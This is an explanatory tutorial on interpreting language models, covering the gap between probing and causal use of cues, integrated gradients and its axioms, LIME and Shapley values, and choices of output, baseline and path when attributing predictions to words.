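# Feature attribution and counterfactual probing of language models, and the limits of both

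## What it means to say that a language model uses a cue

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, such as the next word of a sentence or a word missing from its middle. A *cue* is any property of the input that may influence these predictions, such as a particular word, a person's name, or the language of the text. Some cues should decide the answer, but a *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data and should not decide it. If most of the negative film reviews in a training set come from one website and carry its name, a model can sort those reviews well by the name alone, but it will do badly on reviews from anywhere else.

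Test scores do not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut if the shortcut also works on the test data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that two models with identical outputs can compute them in radically different ways, with one relying on features that generalise and the other on brittle correlations.

Researchers try to tell such models apart with two kinds of methods. *Feature attribution* scores each piece of the input for its contribution to one prediction. *Counterfactual probing* edits a property inside the model, such as which language a word belongs to, and measures whether the prediction changes.

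### From a sentence to a prediction

*Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald, 2023) gives the example "I ate a ____". The blank is a mask token, a special symbol that takes the place of a word. mBERT, one of the models the paper studies, covers 104 languages, so the candidates for the blank include both the English "cherry" and its Spanish equivalent, "cereza".

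The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, the *embedding*, and adds information about the token's position. In mBERT each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (twelve in the original English BERT), and every layer updates every vector in two steps. Attention mixes in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there:

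$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention} + \text{feed-forward}$$

A token's *hidden state* after layer $\ell$ is the vector $h_\ell$ that represents it. The mask token starts with the same embedding in every sentence, so any information about eating or about English in its later hidden states came from the words around it.

At the end the model compares the last hidden state at the blank with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the *logit*. A function called softmax turns logits $u_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

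$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary contained only "cherry", "pizza" and "cereza", with logits of 5, 4 and 0. The probabilities would be 72.7, 26.8 and 0.5 per cent.

A *masked model*, such as BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), learns by filling in blanks and reads the context on both sides. A *next-token model*, such as a chat assistant, reads only what comes before and produces text by predicting one token after another. Either kind can become a *classifier*, a model that outputs a label instead of a word. With masked models, engineers usually add a small output layer, train it on labelled examples, and change the rest of the network very little (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

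The last term is the *gradient*, a list of slopes. If raising one number in an embedding by 0.01 raises a logit by 0.02, the slope for that number is 2. Training adjusts the model's weights using the slopes with respect to those weights, while many attribution methods use the slopes with respect to the input.

### Present, readable, used

"The model uses the language of the text" can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that the cue is *present*, for example that the text is in Spanish, which anyone can check. The next is that the cue is *readable*, meaning that it can be recovered from the model's hidden states. Researchers test this by training a *probe*, a small and often linear classifier, to predict the cue from those states. The strongest claim is that the cue is *used*, meaning that the model's prediction depends on it, and this doesn't follow from either of the other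 two.

For example, an invented sentiment classifier sorts film reviews in English and Spanish. Its last hidden state has two numbers. The first, $h_1$, measures tone from −1 (hostile) to 1 (enthusiastic). The second, $h_2$, is 1 for Spanish and −1 for English. The classifier outputs "positive" when its logit is above zero. Two versions of the classifier differ only in their output layer. Version A computes the logit as $3h_1$, and version B computes it as $3h_1 - h_2$.

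| Review | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Logit in A | Logit in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wonderful film | 1 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Una película maravillosa | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A decent film | 0.2 | −1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Una película decente | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The language has no effect on the score in version A, but in version B every Spanish review scores two points lower than its English equivalent, which is enough to turn the lukewarm one negative. A probe on $h_2$ identifies the language perfectly in both versions, because the hidden states are the same and only the weights after them differ. No probe on $h_2$ could therefore distinguish the biased classifier from the unbiased one. Probing measures which properties one can predict from a representation, but not whether the model uses them. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this perhaps the most important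 concern about probing.

Version A is a plausible design. A pretrained model has learned to fill in blanks, which depends heavily on the language of the text. If engineers then add a sentiment layer and barely change the rest, the hidden states will probably still contain information about the language, whether or not the sentiment prediction depends on it. *Before the Choice* (2026) recounts a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can reach high accuracy on properties that a model does not need for its task.

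A claim that a model uses a cue should also specify whether it means the cue in the input or a copy of it in a particular hidden state. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three internal units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and the output copies the second unit. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can recover $k$ perfectly from the third unit, yet overwriting that unit doesn't change the output. The output still depends on $k$, because changing that input from 4 to 5 raises the sum to 10. An experiment on the text and an experiment on a hidden state can therefore give opposite answers without either being wrong.

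The same gap appears in large models, though less clearly. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads truth from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and decomposed its hidden states into 16,384 features. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to each. The top hundred of each list had twelve features in common. Deleting shared features flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random features flipped 1 per cent. The difference was smaller when they repeated the test with fresh samples, where deleting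 shared features flipped 10.5 per cent of answers and deleting probe-only features flipped 5.9 per cent. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features drove the answers.

A model can also use information that probes mostly fail to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the objects' hidden states, but replacing those states did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed predictions, although probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the information.

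Even a successful probe may detect something other than the property it is meant to detect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance, which suggests that they had learned a pattern that correlated with truth in the original set rather than truth itself.

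Finding out whether a model uses a property requires changing that property and observing the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed doing this inside the model by removing the information that a probe finds, letting the computation continue, and seeing how the behaviour changes.

### Where the two methods act

Feature attribution works on the input as it stands. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define an attribution for a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features as a list of $d$ numbers that divides the credit for $f(x)$ among those features. In a classifier, $f(x)$ is usually the logit of one class, and in a language model the features are tokens. Integrated gradients, the best-known attribution method, adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative reference input to the real one. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading such scores as causal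 effects. A causal effect is the change that follows an outside intervention on a feature, whereas most attribution methods compute a quantity relative to a chosen reference. The two agree only under further assumptions.

Per-token scores also suit some cues better than others. A website's name takes up a token or two, so its score is easy to find. The language of "Una película maravillosa" is a property of all three words, so an attribution for version B has to spread the penalty for Spanish over the same tokens that carry the praise. The score for "maravillosa" therefore does not show how much comes from the praise and how much from the language.

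Counterfactual probing starts from the property, such as a token's language. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell English from Spanish tokens by their hidden states. Without changing the text, they then used a method called AlterRep to push the hidden state at the blank in "I ate a ____" towards the Spanish side, and compared the probabilities of "cherry" and "cereza" before and after. In the invented classifier, the equivalent is to flip $h_2$ from 1 to −1, which leaves the logit of version A unchanged and raises that of version B by two.

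Unlike attribution, this approach requires the researcher to name the property in advance. Davies and Khakzar point out that nobody can know beforehand which properties a model represents, so an experiment may miss the one that matters most. Attribution at least gives a score for every token, including those that nobody suspected.

In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) use "counterfactual probing" in a different sense, for swapping names or demographic terms in a prompt. For example, the analyst changes "She decided to work as" to "Luca decided to work as" and compares the probabilities of the continuations. Govindarajan, Mahowald and colleagues (2023) also study bias in *Counterfactual Probing for the Influence of Affect and Specificity on Intergroup Bias*, but they use the phrase for edits of hidden states, as Srinivasan and colleagues do. A text in which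 one property changes and the rest stays the same is better called a *counterfactual input*, which leaves "counterfactual probing" for edits inside the model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Both methods produce explanations, which can be good in two ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people.

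Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, illustrate the difference with an imagined model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. The explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which a physician finds reasonable, but the prediction depends on the day of the week of the appointment, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. For the reverse case, they imagine a student who asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. If the model has memorised the answer, a faithful explanation would be that it recalled the answer from memory, and the student would learn nothing from it.

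The same thing happens with scores. Suppose a heat map of "Una película maravillosa" highlights only "maravillosa". It is faithful to version A, which uses only tone, but not to version B, because it omits the language, which lowers B's logit by one point. Readers would find the heat map equally plausible for either version, so its plausibility is not evidence of which classifier produced the prediction.

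Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They give the same warning about tests of whether explanations help people do a task. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because they would learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation would be false. Mistaking an unfaithful explanation for a faithful one matters most when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

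They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the computation, so it will always fail to match it on some input, and a single counterexample proves little. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Two weights are enough to answer this for the invented classifiers, but the original BERT has about 100 million, and nobody can work out the answer by reading them. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary between tasks or models.

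## How integrated gradients divides a prediction among its inputs

A prediction is easy to divide among the inputs when the model is linear. Version B of the invented sentiment classifier is linear if we treat its two numbers, $h_1$ for tone and $h_2$ for language, as the input. For "Una película maravillosa" the logit is $3h_1 - h_2 = 3 - 1 = 2$, so tone contributes 3 and language contributes −1. Each contribution is a weight times a value, and the two add up to the logit.

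A deep network has no fixed weight for each input. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which equals the weights in a linear model but changes from one input to the next in a network. *Gradient times input* puts the slope where the weight was:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this product a reasonable starting point, but they show that the gradient can fail even in a network with a single input:

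$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, and stays at 1 for every larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

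This failure is known as *saturation*. The gradient measures only the effect of a small further change, which is near zero once the output has levelled off. A sentiment classifier can saturate too. If a review is full of praise and the probability of "positive" is already 0.999, a slight change to any one word hardly changes that probability, so every word gets a score near zero.

### Adding up slopes along a line

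Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the remedy, also counts the slopes on the way to the input. It starts from a *baseline* $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and marks how far along the line a point lies. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every feature is halfway between its baseline value and its real one. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's total change from its baseline value. Their product is the feature's share of the change in output.

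In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. IG multiplies the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, and gives $x$ a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

The factor in front is zero for any feature with the same value in the baseline and the input, so that feature scores zero even if the model relies on it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that, with a black image as the baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird score zero even if they help the model identify the bird.

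Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With a single step and a baseline of zero, this is gradient times input, and the example scores 0 again. With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at two of them, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{2}{5} = 0.8$. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model.

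Nobody needs to know the true integral to see whether the steps are fine enough, because IG has a property called *completeness*: the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. To see why, write $g(\alpha)$ for the output at fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. A small increase in $\alpha$ moves every feature at once, and the chain rule adds up their effects:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

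Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right. In the example the total should be 1, but five steps give 0.8, so the approximation needs more steps. Checking the total can miss errors in individual scores, because they can cancel out.

The derivation also needs the slopes to exist along the line. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) found that the original paper's condition was too weak because it required only that slopes exist almost everywhere in the input space. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink wherever the two inputs are equal. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that kink, so IG is undefined there. The derivation still holds if the line crosses kinks only at isolated points.

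The scores also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature scores ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), only the second feature changes, so the scores are 0 and 1. Both results are correct because the first explains the change from neither feature to both, while the second explains the change from one feature to both. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline for images and an all-zero embedding for text. The all-zero embedding is harder to justify because it corresponds to no valid input.

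### Why axioms, and which ones

One existing test of attribution methods altered the pixels with the highest scores and measured how far the model's output fell. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered images could be unnatural, so the output might fall only because the network had never seen anything like them. Another test measured how much of the attribution lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object. But the object's surroundings can also affect a model's prediction. For a picture of a cabbage butterfly, IG highlighted the leaf as well as the butterfly.

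Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients (IG), concluded that no test they could think of would show whether a strange result came from the altered data, a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. For example, they trained a classifier to sort questions by the type of answer required, and IG credited the name "charles" with the prediction that a question called for yes or no. This strange score may accurately describe a faulty model, and they took it as a sign that the classifier had learned an undesirable correlation.

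They therefore began with *axioms*, properties that an attribution should have for any model. We write the score of feature $i$ as $A_i(x, x', f)$, or as $A_i$ or $A_i(f)$ when the omitted arguments are clear.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero. | If $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then $A_i \neq 0$ |
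| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores zero. | If $\partial f / \partial x_i = 0$ everywhere, then $A_i = 0$ |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input have the same attributions. | If $f(z) = g(z)$ for all $z$, then $A_i(f) = A_i(g)$ |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores. | $A_i(af + bg) = aA_i(f) + bA_i(g)$ |
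| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output. | $\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Symmetry | Two features that can swap places without changing the output score the same, if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. | If $f$ is unchanged by swapping $i$ and $j$, $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i = A_j$ |

The plain gradient breaks sensitivity (a), as the saturated network showed. Implementation invariance is easier to break than it looks. DeepLIFT, an earlier method, also compares the input with a baseline, but it replaces the slope at each internal unit with a ratio of total changes and multiplies these ratios through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues tried it on two networks:

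$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Networks $f$ and $g$ always have the same output, which rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1). IG gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. Its scores differ because the two networks subtract 1 at different points. $f$ does so after the first layer, so the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and the ReLU passes on only half of that change. $g$ does so within the first layer, so the outer ReLU passes on the whole change. Training can arrive at either version by accident, so an explanation that depends on which one it reached is little help in understanding the prediction.

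IG satisfies all six axioms wherever the integral exists. It uses only the slopes of the function, so networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. A feature that never affects the output has a slope of zero everywhere, so it scores zero. IG is linear because the integral of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the integrals. Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness. If the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, all the others score zero, so that feature's score must equal the whole change in the output.

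The axioms can at best rule out errors made by the attribution method. A user can't determine from them whether "charles" is a real shortcut, and later proofs show that satisfying them does not guarantee a useful answer.

### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to show that IG was more than one acceptable method among many. They defined a wider family, the *path methods*, which add up slopes along any route $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input:

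$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i} \cdot \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The second factor is how fast feature $i$ changes at that point on the path. The total attribution depends only on the path's endpoints, so every path method satisfies completeness, but how that total is divided among the features depends on the path.

They then claimed that path methods are the only methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

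The product $x_1 x_2$ shows why symmetry favours the straight line. Lerma and Lucas note that, for a route from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of $x_1$ is the area under the route and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The diagonal cuts the unit square in half, so each feature scores ½. A route that runs below the diagonal gives $x_1$ a lower score than $x_2$, although the two are interchangeable. Some other curves also split the square evenly, but if the two features take different values anywhere along a route, one can construct a symmetric function for which their scores differ.

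Neither claim holds exactly as stated. The paper based its claim about path methods on a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. In that setting, costs never fall when someone demands more, nobody pays a negative share, and each feature moves in only one direction along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues argued that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks, because a network's output can go down as well as up.

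The counterexample again uses $x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The route takes a detour, going from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). The second leg adds 1 to the score for $x_1$, and the third subtracts 1 from the score for $x_2$. The final scores are therefore 1 and −1, even though the output is 0 at both ends and $x_2$ has the same value in the input as in the baseline. This method still satisfies all four axioms, while any route without a detour gives both inputs a score of 0.

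Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. Under this axiom, no score may be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its real one never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy it together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are path methods whose paths never move a feature away from its real value, and averages of those methods. The proof covers smooth functions, and they extended it to ReLU networks under conditions on where the paths meet points at which the network is not differentiable.

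The claim about symmetry had a different gap. The axiom applies only when two features have equal baselines and equal inputs, so the route can curve in every other case. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method with such a route, though they admitted that it was artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) presents a more practical method, which chooses its route according to the model's gradients in order to reduce noise, and proves that this route also preserves symmetry.

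Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap by adding *affine scale invariance*, which means that attributions don't depend on a feature's units. A model that takes a temperature should produce the same attributions in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, once it is adjusted for the new scale. If a baseline and an input differ in every feature, rescaling can turn them into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1). All features then start equal and end equal, so symmetry requires the path to follow the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into a straight line between the original points. Among single-path methods without detours, IG is the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

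They also singled out IG in ways that don't assume a path. One of these results uses *proportionality*, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. That seems fair for investors who pool their money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it is less obviously sensible for the features of a model. They think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. The theorems show what follows from certain axioms, so a user who has no reason to accept proportionality or scale invariance need not prefer IG.

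### LIME and Shapley values

Two other widely used methods avoid gradients altogether. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one input with a simpler one. For a text, it switches words off in many combinations, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write its aim as

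$$\arg\min_g \; L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $L$ measures how badly the linear model $g$ matches $f$ on the altered copies, $\pi$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. LIME works on any model whose outputs one can observe, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee sensitivity, because the region it explores may lie entirely where $f$ is flat.

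*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much each addition changes the output, and average over all orders. For $n$ features in a set $N$, this gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

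where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

A network usually cannot run with features missing, so someone has to define what it means for a feature to be absent. In SHAP, Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output over inputs that agree with the real one on the features in $S$. They proved that, once the meaning of absence is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties, one of which is a form of completeness. They also found that LIME's regression returns Shapley values with a particular choice of weights $\pi$ and no penalty. Kernel SHAP uses this result to estimate Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs.

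The choice of $v$ matters a great deal if the aim is to find out which cues a model uses. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) considers a model that computes $y^2$ and does not use a second feature, $x$. In the paper's data, $x = 5$ occurs only in one rare case, where $y$ is also 5. Averaging over inputs with $x = 5$ therefore fixes $y$ as well, and the two features get 11.25 each. Similarly, a linear model that predicted the progress of diabetes used only three of ten features, but the other seven also got non-zero scores. A website's name could likewise get a non-zero score in a sentiment classifier that ignores it, because the name tends to appear with hostile words.

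Setting absent features to their baseline values avoids this problem. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting method *Baseline Shapley*. It gives unused features a score of zero and is closely related to IG. Suppose we split each feature's change from baseline to input into many small steps, then compute Shapley values for the steps by averaging over random orderings of all the features' steps together. As the steps get smaller, the paths these orderings follow concentrate around the straight line from baseline to input, and for a smooth function each feature's total approaches its IG score.

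Baseline Shapley switches whole features from baseline to input instead of moving in tiny steps, so it can divide the credit differently from IG. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1), the output rises by 216. IG divides this in the ratio of the inputs, 180 to 36, whereas Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. The gap is much larger for $x_1^{100} x_2$ at (2, 2) with the same baseline. Shapley splits the credit equally because the output is zero if either feature is missing. IG gives $x_1$ a hundred times as much as $x_2$, in line with the exponents, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this split fairer.

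IG also takes less computation than the Shapley method. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so the Shapley method needs 10,000 runs of the network for even a single order of the features, whereas IG needs a few hundred at most. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that the Shapley method's mixtures of input and baseline could distort the scores because they are unlike anything in the training data.

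### One minimum, two answers

The function $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line between these points, $x_1$ is always a third of $x_2$, so the minimum is $x_1$. The slope is therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ along the whole line, and integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

The Shapley value averages each input's credit over the two orders in which the inputs can change. If $x_1$ changes first, the output stays at $\min(1, 0) = 0$ and rises to 1 only when $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the other order $x_1$ gets all the credit, so each input's average is ½.

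Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective". Both results satisfy completeness. IG's result fits the function's local behavior, since a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a small change in $x_2$ does nothing. Shapley's result reflects the fact that the output is 0 if either feature is missing. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same baseline, path and notion of absence. In this example the function is fully known, so we can tell that the disagreement comes entirely from the different paths.

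For this function, IG gives $x_2$ a score of zero, even though setting $x_2$ back to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. A zero score from IG is therefore not evidence that a model would make the same prediction without the feature.

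## Applying attribution to words and generated text

Integrated gradients (IG) requires numerical inputs and a single output, but a language model takes text and produces thousands of logits. To score the words of a prompt, a user must choose an output to explain, a baseline, a path from the baseline to the prompt, and a way to combine the scores for each embedding's dimensions into one number. There is no standard choice for any of these, and each can change which word gets the highest score.

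### Which output to explain

In "I ate a ____", the candidates "cherry", "pizza" and "cereza" had logits of 5, 4 and 0. If some word adds 2 to all three, it raises the logit of "cherry" without changing the prediction, because softmax turns 7, 6 and 2 into the same probabilities as 5, 4 and 0. An attribution for the logit of "cherry" still credits that word.

Explaining the probability avoids this but brings back saturation. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999.

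A user can instead explain why the model prefers a target token $t$ to an alternative $f$:

$$u_t - u_f = \log p_t - \log p_f$$

Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out in this difference. Because IG is linear, a word's score for the contrast is its score for the target minus its score for the alternative. Suppose "ate" scores 3 for both "cherry" and "cereza", since both are edible, while "I" scores 1 for "cherry" and −1.5 for "cereza". The contrast gives "ate" 0 and "I" 2.5, so it identifies the word that favours English. A contrast with "pizza" would not reveal cues about language, so the choice of alternative determines which cues the scores can show.

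The same idea works for whole answers. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) explains the log-probability of a preferred answer, such as a truthful reply, minus that of a dispreferred one, such as a misleading reply to the same question.

Sometimes there is no single right word to explain, for example in a translation with several good continuations. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, therefore measure how strongly a small change to token $t$ can move the model's last hidden state $y$ in a chosen direction $v$:

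$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

If $v$ is the output vector for "cherry", the score is the length of the plain gradient of that word's logit. If $v$ is the direction in which a small push changes the whole probability distribution the most, the score shows which tokens influence the distribution. If $v$ is the direction of $y$ itself, the score shows which tokens control the model's confidence. Each version needs one gradient and no baseline.

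### From a vector to one number

IG gives a score to every number in an embedding, so each token in BERT gets 768 scores. Adding them up preserves completeness, and the sign of the total shows whether the token counted for or against the output. Using the length of the score vector instead loses both completeness and the sign, and can reverse the ranking of tokens. If one token has the scores 3 and −3 and another has 1 and 1, the sums are 0 and 2, but the lengths are about 4.2 and 1.4.

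Nguyen and colleagues use the sum, while Liu and colleagues use the length. The difference grows when a user scores a word of several tokens or a sentence. Positive and negative sums can cancel when added across tokens, but lengths are never negative, so adding lengths tends to give longer passages higher scores.

### Which baseline means "nothing"

Besides the all-zero embedding, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists padding tokens and mask tokens as possible baselines for text. Padding tokens fill unused space when a computer processes texts of different lengths together.

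In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) argues for using the mask token as the baseline in models that have one. The padding token gains no meaning in training, so its embedding may happen to lie close to some words and far from others. Since IG multiplies the average slope by the distance from the baseline, a word close to the padding token could get a low score for that reason alone. The mask token replaces all kinds of words during training, so its embedding should ideally be about equally close to all of them.

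A mask token used as the baseline still has a learned meaning, and attribution can't measure the importance of any mask tokens already in the input. In "I ate a ____", the blank is a mask token, so it always scores zero, just as a blackbird's black pixels do against a black baseline.

### The space between words

An embedding table holds only one vector per token. BERT's has about 30,000 vectors in a space of 768 dimensions. With a zero baseline, the straight line to "good" consists of scaled-down copies of its vector. The halfway point is half that vector, which is not the embedding of any word. Such points are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on, so the slopes there may have little to do with how the model processes real text.

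Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed bending the path so that it stays near real words. In the version that did best on average, the path for each word takes shape as follows:

1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
2. Adjust each neighbour so that all its coordinates lie between those of the word and those of the baseline. Coordinates that already do so stay as they are. The others take the word's own value, moved by $1/m$ of the way to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of steps.
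3. Choose the neighbour that needed the smallest adjustment, and use its adjusted version as the next point on the path.
4. Repeat the search from that neighbour until the path has enough points.

Suppose "good" lies at (4, 2), the baseline at (0, 0), and $m$ is 4. Two neighbours are "fine" at (2, 2.2) and "great" at (5, 1). The first coordinate of "fine" is within range, but the second is too high and becomes 1.5, a move of 0.7. "Great" would have to move by 2, to (3, 1). "Fine" moves less, so the path goes from "good" to (2, 1.5). The first point on the straight line would have been (3, 1.5), which is 1.1 from the nearest word rather than 0.7. The method then multiplies each slope by the change in that coordinate between consecutive points and adds the results. No coordinate moves away from its target, so this is a path method without detours, and completeness still holds apart from the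 error of using few steps.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three BERT-family models and three sets of film reviews, with the padding token as the baseline. The bent paths ran closer to real words, and they report that the method gave better explanations than IG and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. They judged the explanations mainly by how the prediction changed when they removed the highest-scoring words or kept only those words.

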